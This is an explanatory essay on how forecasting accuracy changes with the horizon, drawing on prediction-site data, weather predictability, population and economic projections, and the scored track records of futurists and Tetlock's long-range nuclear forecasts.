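Websites where anyone can record a forecast offer many more horizons to compare. For *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous blogger niplav downloaded the settled yes-or-no questions from two such sites, Metaculus and PredictionBook. PredictionBook opened in 2008 and lets users write their own questions, which can be as personal as whether a friend will be happy about something. Any user can declare the answer. Metaculus opened in 2015 and requires written criteria for each question, and its staff decide the outcomes.

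The PredictionBook data held about 44,000 forecasts on 13,356 questions. The Metaculus data held about 48,000 entries, but on only 557 questions. Each Metaculus entry records the community's median forecast at some moment, not an individual's forecast, and usually differs little from the entry before, so the effective sample is much smaller than 48,000.

The longest forecast horizon was just over ten years on PredictionBook and just under four on Metaculus. On both sites, half the forecasts had horizons of about four months or less, and more than three-quarters had horizons under a year. The data therefore mostly cover the short term and the early part of the medium term.

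niplav compared horizon with Brier score in three ways. In the first two rows below, a positive correlation means that forecasts were worse at longer horizons.

| Comparison | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts pooled | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| One question with another, by time from opening to settling | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Earlier and later forecasts on the same question | Earlier ones worse | Earlier ones worse |

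The pooled correlations are very weak, with horizon accounting for less than 0.05% of the variation in scores. On PredictionBook, more distant forecasts even scored slightly better than nearer ones.

The comparison between questions shows the same odd pattern. PredictionBook questions that took longer to settle got better forecasts, with the Brier score improving by about 0.008 for each extra year. The Metaculus correlation is not evidence of a trend by itself, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about four times in five.

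Only the third comparison, in which niplav followed each question over its lifetime, gave the intuitive result. Forecasts generally became more accurate as the settling date approached. On average, each extra month before that date worsened the Brier score by about 0.09 on Metaculus and 0.07 on PredictionBook.

Accuracy plausibly falls as the horizon grows, but this rate is not believable. It would give forecasts made a little over a year ahead a Brier score above 1, which is impossible. The PredictionBook figure is especially sensitive to which questions are included. When niplav included every question with at least two forecasts, the average rate was more than 1 per day. It became sensible only after niplav dropped all questions with fewer than ten forecasts, which left 849 questions.

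### Why the more distant questions got better scores

Forecasts on any one question are less accurate the earlier they are made, but people often do better on the questions that take longest to resolve. This could be because people ask easier questions about the distant future than about next month.

Suppose a forecasting site asks two questions. One is whether a stable country will lose territory within five years, which has a true chance of 2%. The other is whether a divided parliament will pass a bill in three weeks, which has a true chance of 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster answers each question at the start and again near its end. At the second forecast, the country question has one year left and no territory has been lost, so the remaining risk is about 0.4%. The parliament votes tomorrow, and the news has moved that forecast to either 90% or 10%.

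| Question | Horizon | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country loses territory | 5 years | 2% | 0.020 |
| Country loses territory | 1 year | 0.4% | 0.004 |
| Parliament passes the bill | 3 weeks | 50% | 0.25 |
| Parliament passes the bill | 1 day | 90% or 10% | 0.09 |

On each question, the later forecast is more accurate. But the two forecasts with horizons of a year or more have an average score of 0.012, while the two made within three weeks average 0.17 (lower is better). Pooling all four would therefore make accuracy appear to improve as the horizon grows. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

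The five-year forecast of 2% scores more than twelve times better than the three-week forecast of 50%, although neither shows any skill beyond the base rate.

A larger set of 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts fits this explanation. The last column gives the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the score that the same forecasts would have earned with perfect calibration. This score rises as forecasters become less confident and their probabilities move closer to 50%.

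| Horizon | Forecasts | Average Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Between the first row and the last, the actual score improves by 0.022 and the score with perfect calibration improves by 0.020. Nearly all the gain therefore comes from people giving more confident answers to the distant questions, and those answers were about as well calibrated as the short-range ones. The gain doesn't come from better forecasters taking on the distant questions, since the mix of novices and regulars was much the same in every row.

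These forecasters overestimated how likely events were to happen, and did so more at longer horizons. The best simple correction would have lowered a 60% forecast to about 55% if it was made less than a year ahead, but to about 41% if it was made more than five years ahead. These figures are rough because few of the forecasts looked that far ahead. Even so, anyone who took a distant 60% forecast at face value would have been badly misled, despite the better average score.

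On Metaculus, accuracy follows the more familiar pattern and falls slightly as the horizon grows. Across 798 questions, the community's average score was 0.151 for forecasts made within a year of the question settling and about 0.17 for earlier ones (lower is better). The community was also less confident at longer horizons, as good forecasters should be when they know less.

niplav suggests that people put different subjects to the distant future. Questions about population or climate can draw on good models, while many short-range questions are about markets and elections. Organisers can add to the difference. The Good Judgment Project, for example, deliberately left out questions with obvious answers, whereas anyone can ask PredictionBook whether something far-fetched will happen by 2030.

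Some of the pattern may also come from how niplav measured the horizon, which ran to the day a question actually settled. Suppose a hundred questions each ask whether some unlikely event will happen within five years, and forecasters give them all the same low probability on the same day. If one of the events happens after three weeks, its question settles then, and the forecasts on it count as bad three-week forecasts. The questions on which nothing happens stay open for the full five years, and the forecasts on them count as good five-year forecasts. Distant forecasts would then look better than near ones, even though the probabilities were the same.

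### Why the data give no single limit

niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead people can see, by fitting curves to the pooled forecasts and finding where they come close to chance. Both curves approach a Brier score of 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, and niplav counted 0.24 as close enough. With *t* as the horizon in days, the two curves are

$$B_1(t)=\frac{0.25}{1+e^{-kt}} \qquad\qquad B_2(t)=0.25\,(1-b^{\,t})$$

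where the fitting procedure chooses *k* and *b*. On the Metaculus forecasts, the first curve reaches 0.24 after 1,339 days, or about 3.6 years. The second reaches it after 75 days.

Both numbers come from the same forecasts, and they differ mainly because the curves start at different points. At a horizon of zero, the first curve gives a score of 0.125, as though forecasters were still quite unsure when the answer became known, while the second gives zero. The actual scores average 0.17, and half of them come from the last four months. The first curve can rise to that level slowly, but the second has to rise steeply within weeks, which already brings it almost to 0.25.

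The two curves fit the data about equally well, with an average squared error of 0.031 for the first and 0.035 for the second. niplav prefers the first, mostly because people forecasting a hundred days ahead are plainly not guessing at random, but warns readers, "don't believe these numbers too much."

For PredictionBook, the first curve gives a limit of 18 years, well beyond the longest horizon in the data, and the second gives about an hour and a half. Both curves have the wrong shape for this data, because neither can bend downwards and the PredictionBook scores improve slightly as the horizon grows. niplav points out that accuracy need not fall steadily even in principle. A swinging double pendulum is harder to predict one second ahead than one hour ahead, because in an hour it will be hanging still.

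Fitting a separate curve to each question doesn't help. About 69% of the Metaculus questions then have a limit of between one and ten days, but the average limit is far longer than the age of the universe because the fitted curve is almost flat on some questions. The most common limit on both sites is 4.18 days, which niplav thinks is probably a by-product of the fitting.

The main problem, which better curves would not solve, is that 0.25 is the wrong score to treat as the limit of foresight. Only about three in ten Metaculus questions resolve as "yes". A person who knew only that could answer 30% every time and get a Brier score of about 0.21, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the particular question can still stay below 0.24. On the question about the stable country, knowing only the base rate gives a score of 0.02. Each kind of question has its own score at which forecasts are no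 better than the base rate, and forecasts approach that score at different speeds as the horizon grows. A single limit for all questions would mostly reflect which questions people happened to ask.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would put the same kind of question to the same forecasters at several horizons. For example, they could forecast whether each of fifty governments will still be in office in three months, one year, three years and ten years. The organisers would fix those dates in advance and score each forecast under its planned horizon, so that a ten-year question would still count as long-range if the government fell early. They would also spread the questions over several periods to keep the outcomes reasonably independent.

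They would then compare the forecasters with a separate baseline at each horizon. Suppose each government has a 10% chance of falling in any year. About 41% will then fall within five years, and someone who always forecasts the base rate will score 0.09 at one year and 0.24 at five. If the forecasters score 0.06 at one year and 0.12 at five, their raw score doubles, but their skill score rises from 33% to 50% because they improve on the base rate by a larger proportion at five years.

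Parts of Tetlock's 2005 study come close to this design. Tetlock asked about the next election and the next two elections in the same democracies, and about inflation over two and five years in the same countries. The published averages combine these pairs with his other questions, but they are still better evidence than the website data, because Tetlock chose the questions and fixed the answers in advance. They suggest that accuracy starts low and falls gradually between one and five years. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters started much higher, and their discrimination held roughly steady out to about a year.

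Such tests are rare because their full results aren't available until the longest horizon has passed. ForecastBench has large sets of similar questions and could eventually provide such a test as its longer-range questions resolve.

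## Why is the distant future harder to predict, and why is some of it not?

How fast accuracy falls depends on where the uncertainty comes from. An error in measuring today's weather can double every day, but an error in counting today's ten-year-olds barely grows over thirty years. Some questions even get easier to forecast further ahead.

### Small errors that multiply

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting data grows by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. If the starting error is $e_0$ and the growth rate is $\lambda$, the error after time $t$ is

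$$e(t)=e_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

A forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest one its user can tolerate, which happens at

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\text{tolerance}}{e_0}$$

Because of the logarithm, halving the starting error lengthens the forecast by only $\ln 2/\lambda$, the time the error takes to double. Suppose errors double every day, the starting temperatures are off by 0.1 °C, and a forecast is useless once it is off by 3.2 °C. The error reaches that size after five doublings, so the forecast lasts five days. Halving the starting error adds a sixth day. A fifteen-day forecast would need starting temperatures accurate to a ten-thousandth of a degree.

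Weather forecasters usually say they can predict at most about two weeks ahead, and credit this limit to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) instead traces the figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, or about three times in two weeks.

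Lorenz's 1969 work suggested that better measurements could not extend the limit indefinitely. The formula above implies that they could, because each halving of the error adds another day, however small the error already is. But small eddies change faster than large weather systems, so tiny errors double faster than large ones. If the first halving added a day and each later one added half as much time as the one before, endless halvings would add 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two days in total. Meteorologists call this finite limit the "real" butterfly effect.

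Forecasts of large-scale weather are now useful up to nine or ten days ahead. Researchers quoted in idw's *The limits of weather forecasting* (2024) estimate that cutting the uncertainty in a forecast's starting conditions by 80% to 90% would add four or five days, reaching the atmosphere's own limit of about two weeks.

Vonich and Hakim challenged that limit with GraphCast, an AI model that learned to forecast from decades of weather records. Researchers can trace an error in GraphCast's forecast back to the starting values that caused it. For 732 forecasts from 2020, Vonich and Hakim repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to make the forecasts match the weather that had followed. This reduced errors ten days ahead by 86% on average. They tuned a smaller set of 61 forecasts against 32 days of weather, and these stayed useful for 27.5 days.

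Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the tuning required knowing the next month's weather. Some of the tuning also compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error four days ahead fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. They still think the best explanation is that large-scale weather is predictable for at least a month, and that fast-growing small errors may have little effect on it.

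AI weather models generally lack the butterfly effect. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. One version of Pangu-Weather moves forward 24 hours at a time, and its forecasts stay useful for 9.3 days. Another moves forward one hour at a time and learned from finer changes. In that version, tiny errors grow much more like they do in a physics-based model, and forecasts stay useful for only two days.

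Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a model to run the weather backwards, which physics should make practically impossible, and it remained skilful 6.5 days into the past. Slow error growth in such a model is therefore weak evidence that errors grow slowly in the real atmosphere. Leaving out fine detail does help with forecasting, because the model learns the average effect of small processes without the errors they would bring.

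Real-time weather forecasts more than two weeks ahead are only slightly better than historical averages. Since August 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a contest in which teams forecast temperature, air pressure and rainfall three and four weeks ahead. The baseline is climatology, the usual weather for the place and time of year. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that five models beat this baseline in the first season and seven in the second.

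In the second season, ECMWF's own physics-based model improved on climatology for temperature by about 6% three weeks ahead and 4% four weeks ahead (ECMWF, *DJF Awards Webinar*, 2026). Its rain forecasts were 1% better than climatology at three weeks and slightly worse at four. In the first season, the rain forecasts of all six official weather centres in the comparison had done worse than climatology, according to *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026). ECMWF (2026) reports that more teams have beaten climatology since then. These forecasts cover whole weeks and can draw on conditions that change slowly, so their small successes do not refute a two-week limit on forecasting a particular day's weather.

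### Shocks and risks that accumulate

Many quantities have no tendency to return to where they were. An interest rate may move up or down each year, and next year's move starts from wherever this year's ended. If the yearly moves are independent and typically of size $\sigma$, the quantity follows a random walk, and the typical gap between today's value and the value $T$ years from now is

$$\sigma\sqrt{T}$$

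With moves of one percentage point a year, the gap is typically one point after one year, two after four, five after 25 and ten after a hundred. Uncertainty keeps growing, but much more slowly than in a chaotic system. The second doubling, from two points to four, takes twelve years, while in the weather example every doubling takes a day.

Uncertainty about whether something will happen at least once can rise and then fall. If an event has the same chance $h$ every year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens within $T$ years is

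$$p=1-(1-h)^T$$

As before, the best Brier score anyone can expect is $p(1-p)$. For an event with a 2% chance each year:

| Horizon | Probability of at least one event | Best expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 0.02 |
| 10 years | 18% | 0.15 |
| 34 years | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100 years | 87% | 0.12 |
| 200 years | 98% | 0.02 |

If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, predicting whether it will happen within two hundred years is about as easy as predicting whether it will happen within one. The hardest horizon is 34 years, when the chance that it will have happened is about even. For small risks, the hardest horizon is roughly 0.7/$h$ years, where $h$ is the yearly chance. This comes to seven years if the yearly chance is 10% and seven hundred if it is 0.1%.

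In practice, forecasters have to estimate $h$, and errors in that estimate matter most at middle distances. Suppose the true yearly chance is 3% and a forecaster believes it is 1%. On a one-year question, this error worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0004. On a 34-year question, the forecaster says 29% when the right answer is 65%, and the error worsens the expected score by 0.13.

People also combine yearly risks badly. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war compounds to 63.4% over a century, but adding the yearly chances gives 100% and averaging them gives 1%. Experiments have repeatedly found that people underestimate how fast risk accumulates. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people often judge a country's character and then turn that judgment into a number. A regime that looks aggressive looks equally aggressive over any period, so a forecaster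 might put the chance of an attack at 50% over five years and 60% over both ten and 25. If the risk is constant, 50% over five years means 75% over ten and 97% over 25.

### When the rules change

All these formulas use numbers estimated from the past, such as a growth rate for errors or a yearly risk, and those numbers can change over long periods. The economist Robert Lucas made this criticism of economic models in 1976. In the United States in the 1960s, low unemployment had gone with higher inflation, which suggested that a government could increase employment by accepting faster price rises. Inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, after workers and firms had come to expect inflation and built it into wages and prices.

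Even a small yearly chance of such a change matters over decades. If a pattern has a 3% chance of breaking down each year, the chance that it still holds is 74% after 10 years, 47% after 25 and 22% after 50. A model that assumes the pattern will last may be reasonably calibrated at 10 years but badly overconfident at 50.

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects it. He thought nobody could predict future discoveries scientifically, even in principle, because anyone who could state one today would already have made it.

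This argument still allows some kinds of forecast. Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. People can also forecast that a discovery will come without knowing what it is. A health official can estimate the chance of a better malaria vaccine within ten years without knowing its formula, and engineers extrapolate progress in batteries, solar panels and AI without knowing which inventions will sustain it. The argument applies most strongly to detailed predictions about a society many inventions from now, when each invention depends on the ones before.

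Forecasts can also change the events they describe. Suppose a town has an 80% chance of an epidemic if nobody acts, and a vaccination campaign would cut the chance to 10%. The town will vaccinate only if the published forecast is above 50%. Then no published forecast can be right, because any forecast above 50% lowers the chance to 10%, and any forecast of 50% or below leaves it at 80%.

If people respond gradually, an accurate forecast may exist. Say that publishing a probability $f$ lowers the true chance to $0.8\,(1-f/2)$. The forecast that matches its own effect solves

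$$f=0.8\,(1-f/2)$$

which gives 57%. A forecaster who ignored the response and published 80% would push the true chance down to 48%. Responses can also work in the other direction, as when a prediction that a bank will fail starts a run on it.

Over longer horizons, people have more time to respond in ways that change the outcome. For example, some experts think nuclear deterrence is fragile. Tetlock and colleagues note that whether these experts turn out to be right depends partly on whether governments react by arming or by supporting disarmament.

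### Answers that arrive too late to learn from

Slow feedback makes forecasters worse even when the subject is predictable. Tetlock and colleagues expect experts to turn their knowledge into accurate forecasts only if they can find out how their earlier forecasts turned out. Someone who forecasts the next day's weather on 250 days a year sees about 10,000 results in a forty-year career. Someone who makes ten-year forecasts one after another sees four, and someone who makes 25-year forecasts sees one. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a review of population forecasting, says that forecasters have probably died by the time anyone can check their projections.

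Making many long-range forecasts at once helps only a little, because their outcomes are not independent. Researchers can test a fixed method without waiting years by applying it to old data and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. They can't fairly test a person this way if that person already knows the history.

### Population and the people already born

Population is one of the easiest things to forecast far ahead because most people alive today will still be alive in thirty or forty years. Leaving migration aside, we can estimate how many people will be forty in 2056 by counting today's ten-year-olds and subtracting those likely to die before then. Forecasters also have to guess how many children people will have, but those children won't make up most of the population for decades.

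In 1958, the United Nations projected a world population of 6.28 billion in 2000. The UN's later estimate for that year was 6.06 billion, so the 42-year projection was 3.6% too high. The National Research Council found that the UN's later projections for 2000 were also too high, by 1% to 4%, except for the 1968 projection, which was 7% too high. The main reason was that birth rates fell faster than expected in several countries.

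Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about UN projections since 1968. Most were within 1% or 2% of the latest estimates, and none was off by more than 5%. That maximum is lower than the Council's worst figure, perhaps because the UN keeps revising its estimates of past populations. By 1996 it had changed its figure for 1950 seventeen times.

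The errors were smallest for people who had already been born but were not yet old. In projections for large regions of the world, the numbers of people aged roughly 15 to 64 were within 2% of later estimates. In Europe and North America, projections made 15 years ahead had 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people aged eighty or over. Demographers had expected more births and a smaller fall in old-age death rates than occurred.

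Forecasts of world population are more accurate than forecasts for individual countries because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The average error for a country was about 3% when the forecast was made, because nobody knew the current population exactly. It was just under 5% five years ahead and rose by about 2.5 percentage points for every further five years, reaching 17% at thirty years. At twenty years, the average error was 19% for countries with fewer than a million people and 4% for those with more than 100 million.

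Unlike the data from forecasting websites, this record covers the same kind of question at every horizon. But the forecasters might have improved over time, which would make older, longer-range forecasts look worse. The Council compared forecasts made equally far ahead and found only small improvements from the 1970s to the 1990s, so most of the extra error in longer-range forecasts comes from the longer horizon.

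The error grows by nearly the same amount each year, which fits a wrong assumption about birth rates better than it fits independent yearly shocks. A wrong assumption adds a similar error every year, while independent shocks would make the total error grow more and more slowly, with the square root of time.

Knowing who is alive today helps less with forecasts for 2100, when most of the population will be people not yet born. In 2019, the UN expected the world's population to reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing. In 2022, it expected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s. In 2024, it lowered the peak to 10.3 billion, and its forecast for 2100 was about 700 million lower than a decade earlier, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). Over the same decade, the UN raised its probability of a peak this century from 30% to 80%,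 according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*.

Some economists expect a much earlier peak. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) argue that births worldwide have probably already fallen below the rate needed to replace the population, with the fall concentrated in poor and middle-income countries. Their model puts the peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to a report by the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻, *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). A forecaster who relied on high birth rates in poorer countries to offset low ones elsewhere would have missed this change. The UN's good record covers forecasts up to about forty years ahead, so it can't settle a disagreement about the 2080s.

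### Physical constraints and steady trends

Climate scientists can say useful things about the climate in 2050, although nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next month. A weather forecast depends on the exact state of the atmosphere, while climate is the average and range of weather over many years. Those averages depend mainly on how much energy the planet receives and how much it loses to space. Small eddies may determine whether it rains in Chicago on 10 July, but July there will still be warmer than January.

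Suppose a planet warms by 0.02 °C a year, and each year's temperature also strays from that trend by a typical 0.1 °C, independently of other years. These figures are roughly the Earth's. The chance that next year will be warmer than this one is only about 56%, because the yearly variation is much larger than the yearly warming. That chance rises to 92% for the tenth year from now and almost 100% for the thirtieth. The long-range question is much easier because the warming adds up while the variation stays the same size.

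This works only if the warming continues. On Earth, warming depends heavily on future greenhouse gas emissions, and therefore on policies and inventions. Physics constrains how the climate responds to a given path of emissions, but we can't use it to predict which path people will take.

A steady trend can also outweigh accumulating shocks. An economy might grow by 2% in a typical year, with independent yearly shocks of about three percentage points. After $T$ years, growth has contributed about $2T$ points, while the shocks typically add up to about $3\sqrt T$ points. The chance that the economy will be larger than today is about 75% after one year and over 99.9% after 25.

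The size of the increase becomes harder to predict further ahead. After 25 years, a range with a 68% chance of containing the answer runs from about 42% to 92% larger, assuming the forecaster knows the long-run growth rate. If that rate is uncertain by one point a year, the error could add 25 points over the period, more than the 15 points from the shocks.

### Economic forecasts 10, 25 and 50 years ahead

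Growth rates are easier to forecast far ahead than interest rates because they return to an average. If a fraction $\rho$ of this year's distance from the average carries over to the next, the expected distance after $T$ years is $\rho^T$ times today's. Uncertainty about a single year's value also stops growing. If one-year forecasts are typically off by $\sigma$, very distant ones are typically off by

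$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) estimated this carry-over for ten economic measures. The middle estimates were 0.24 for growth in output per person, 0.62 for inflation, 0.90 for short-term interest rates and 1.00 for long-term interest rates. With a carry-over of 0.62, inflation that starts five points above its average should be about three points above it after one year and about one point above it after three. A forecast for a single year in the distant future is only about 27% more uncertain than a forecast for next year. With a carry-over of 1.00, the rate follows a random walk, so uncertainty keeps growing without limit as the forecast extends further ahead.

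Lunsford and West then tested how well simple models estimate the uncertainty of their forecasts. They used 136 series from rich countries and Chile, most of them beginning in the 1870s. They gave each model 48 years of data, used it to forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated this. Each forecast included an interval that should contain the true average 68% of the time.

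The table shows how often it did. The middle column covers measures that tend to return to an average, such as growth and inflation, using a model that assumes they will. The last column covers measures that wander, such as interest rates, using a random walk. Each main figure is the median, and the brackets show the range of the middle half of the results.

| Period forecast | Measures that return to an average | Measures that wander |
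|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 70% (61% to 80%) | 70% (58% to 77%) |
| 25 years | 66% (53% to 78%) | 72% (39% to 84%) |
| 50 years | 54% (28% to 80%) | 78% (44% to 89%) |

Lunsford and West consider these models reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, though their conclusion about the random walk at 25 years relies on a further test of the whole forecast distribution. They found no model well calibrated at 50 years. There is also less evidence for longer forecasts, because 150 years of data provide at most ten separate 10-year periods, four 25-year periods and two 50-year periods.

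Ten-year forecast intervals depend heavily on the choice of model. The simplest model treats every year as an independent draw around the historical average. Its intervals were too narrow for interest rates and the other measures that wander, and contained the true average only 13% of the time. A random walk produces intervals that are too wide for growth and inflation. They contained the true average 95% of the time, but were more than six times as wide as the simplest model's.

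A forecaster can always catch more outcomes by widening the interval, so the proportion caught says little about usefulness. Lunsford and West therefore also used a score that penalises both width and misses. For a 68% interval, it is

$$\text{width}+6.25\times\text{distance by which the outcome falls outside}$$

and lower is better. If the outcome is 4%, an interval from 3% to 5% scores 2 and one from 1% to 7% scores 6. If the outcome is 6%, the narrow interval scores 8.25 and the wide one still scores 6. On growth, inflation and the other measures that return to an average, the best-calibrated models scored about the same as the simplest one at ten and 25 years. They were more honest about their uncertainty, but their wider intervals used up the gain.

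Suppose the interest rate on government debt is 4% and follows a random walk with yearly moves of about one point. The 68% interval for its average over the next 25 years runs from roughly 1% to 7%. A government that owes a full year's national income would then pay, on average, between 1% and 7% of that income in interest each year. Even if the interval is perfectly calibrated, a finance minister who could afford 3% but not 6% would not know whether to borrow.

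## What does the record of forecasts for ten years or more show?

The United Nations' population projections are easy to score because they give numbers for specific dates, which few other long-range forecasts do. In his review of long-range forecasting for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for large collections of old forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them.

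### Why most old forecasts teach little

Many old forecasts are as vague as the one from 1964 about "high-IQ machines". Forecasters that year also predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but they didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable.

Even precisely worded forecasts can be hard to score. A 1972 forecast said that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The true figure for 2000 was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005. A strict judge would mark the forecast wrong, while a lenient one might call it nearly right because it was less than 3% too high. But it also overestimated the rise since 1972 by almost a quarter. Sometimes the facts themselves are in doubt. When researchers tried to check a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, they found two sources that disagreed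 substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

Old forecasts also rarely come with probabilities. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is perfectly calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Most of the forecasters Muehlhauser looked at didn't say how confident they were, or used words such as "possibly" and "likely", which mean very different things to different people.

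Without a baseline, nobody can tell how hard the forecasts were. Anyone can build an accurate record by making easy predictions, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years. Tetlock's 2005 study could compare experts with random guessing because each question had a fixed set of possible answers, which old forecasts seldom have.

The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. Most organisers had no plan to check the results, and Muehlhauser found no sign that anyone involved in even the best-known exercises later checked them. Few exercises had several people or methods compete on the same questions.

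### What studies of old technology forecasts found

A few researchers have scored old technology forecasts. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they called "very likely" to arrive by the end of the century. Richard Albright (2002) reviewed the list, and a panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications correct but fewer than half of those in other fields, which is a poor result for events considered very likely.

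Fye and colleagues (2013) compared technology forecasts made by different methods, and found that forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods or had shorter horizons. They also compared the forecasts with a model of random guessing, which Muehlhauser did not find convincing. Open Philanthropy then paid for a follow-up on long-range forecasts, by Mullins (2018), which treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in roughly a given year. This can make a correct forecast look wrong. If someone correctly forecast that cars would average 28 miles per gallon in 2000, but cars had first reached that figure in 1988, this method would count the forecast as twelve years off. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusions from the study.

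In *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked how well thoughtful people predict future technology when they aren't specialists in prediction. He examined predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose them because their fame came from their stories and did not depend on having predicted correctly.

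The consultancy Arb Research scored the predictions in about eight weeks. It collected 475 files of the writers' essays, books and interviews, roughly a third of their non-fiction, and ignored the fiction. According to Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, the scorers gave each prediction two points if it was clearly right, one if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and none if it was clearly wrong. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something already widely known, to 5, for something no existing trend suggested. Karnofsky then excluded the few predictions for less than thirty years ahead.

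The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Futurist predictions*. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, several of whom had made predictions that were too vague to score or too far ahead to check. Luu then added some people remembered for good predictions, to see what they had done differently.

| Forecaster | Who did the scoring | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
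| Isaac Asimov | Arb Research | about 50% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | Arb Research | about 50% |
| Robert Heinlein | Arb Research | about 35% |
| Patrick Dixon, futurist | Luu | 10% |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist | Luu | 7% |
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Luu | 3% |
| Steve Yegge, software engineer | Luu | 50% |
| Bryan Caplan, economist | Caplan | 100% (23 bets) |

We can't tell from the table who was the best forecaster, because the questions were so different. Caplan's perfect record comes from betting against people who had made rash claims. Heinlein's correct predictions include the absence of time travel. Heinlein also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it, so one of the two was bound to come true. Asimov's correct predictions were harder to make. In 1964, for example, he foresaw telephones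 with screens on which people could study documents and read books.

Karnofsky thinks getting half of such predictions right is impressive, but admits that there is no clear benchmark and that others may judge differently. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, calls the writers' results not great but not terrible.

A forecaster's score depends as much on the judging as on the questions. An article praising Kurzweil claimed that 86% of 147 predictions were right or essentially right. Luu graded the list that the article relied on and got 7%. Karnofsky looked at two other assessments and calls Kurzweil's record somewhere between mediocre and fine. Judges can disagree even when they use the same rules. Spicer had an AI model re-score an Asimov article under Arb's system, and the model gave the same score as Arb's judges to seven of the ten predictions that both had picked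 out.

Luu's review is more useful for showing how long-range predictions go wrong. In 2001, Kurzweil said that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year, so that people could expect to live indefinitely. Luu points out that the gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poor countries catching up. Kurzweil had overstated the trend and then assumed that it would accelerate. By 2016, he expected life expectancy to start rising by more than a year every year around 2029.

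Even a correct trend can lead to a wrong forecast. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get much cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many lines. In Luu's view, the futurists failed mostly because they applied one or two big ideas to subjects they barely understood. The people who did well knew their fields in depth and examined their own mistakes. Luu cites people at Microsoft who foresaw, in internal memos from the 1990s, that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. Luu's account fits Tetlock's finding that foxes do better than hedgehogs. But it is weak evidence about long horizons, because Luu chose the successful forecasters from memory and most of Yegge's predictions looked only five to ten years ahead.

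*Futurism's Track Record* offers a more detailed impression, based on reading many old predictions. It judges that past futurists were much better than the educated opinion of their day at foreseeing which technologies would become possible, but were often too optimistic about the timing and showed little ability to predict the social consequences. That may well be right, but without probabilities or a baseline, nobody can say how much skill the futurists had.

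### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Stronger evidence requires long-range forecasts with precise questions, stated probabilities and a baseline. Tetlock collected some in 1988 and 1997 as a side project while researching his 2005 book. He and his colleagues scored them after the last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and confirm this with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether part of a country would break away or a border would move. For every question, they gave separate probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

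Some forecasters complained that multiples of 10% were too coarse for unlikely events, and Tetlock told them to answer 0% if they thought the true probability was closer to 0% than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all the answers were 0%. The forecasters spent only a minute or two on each country.

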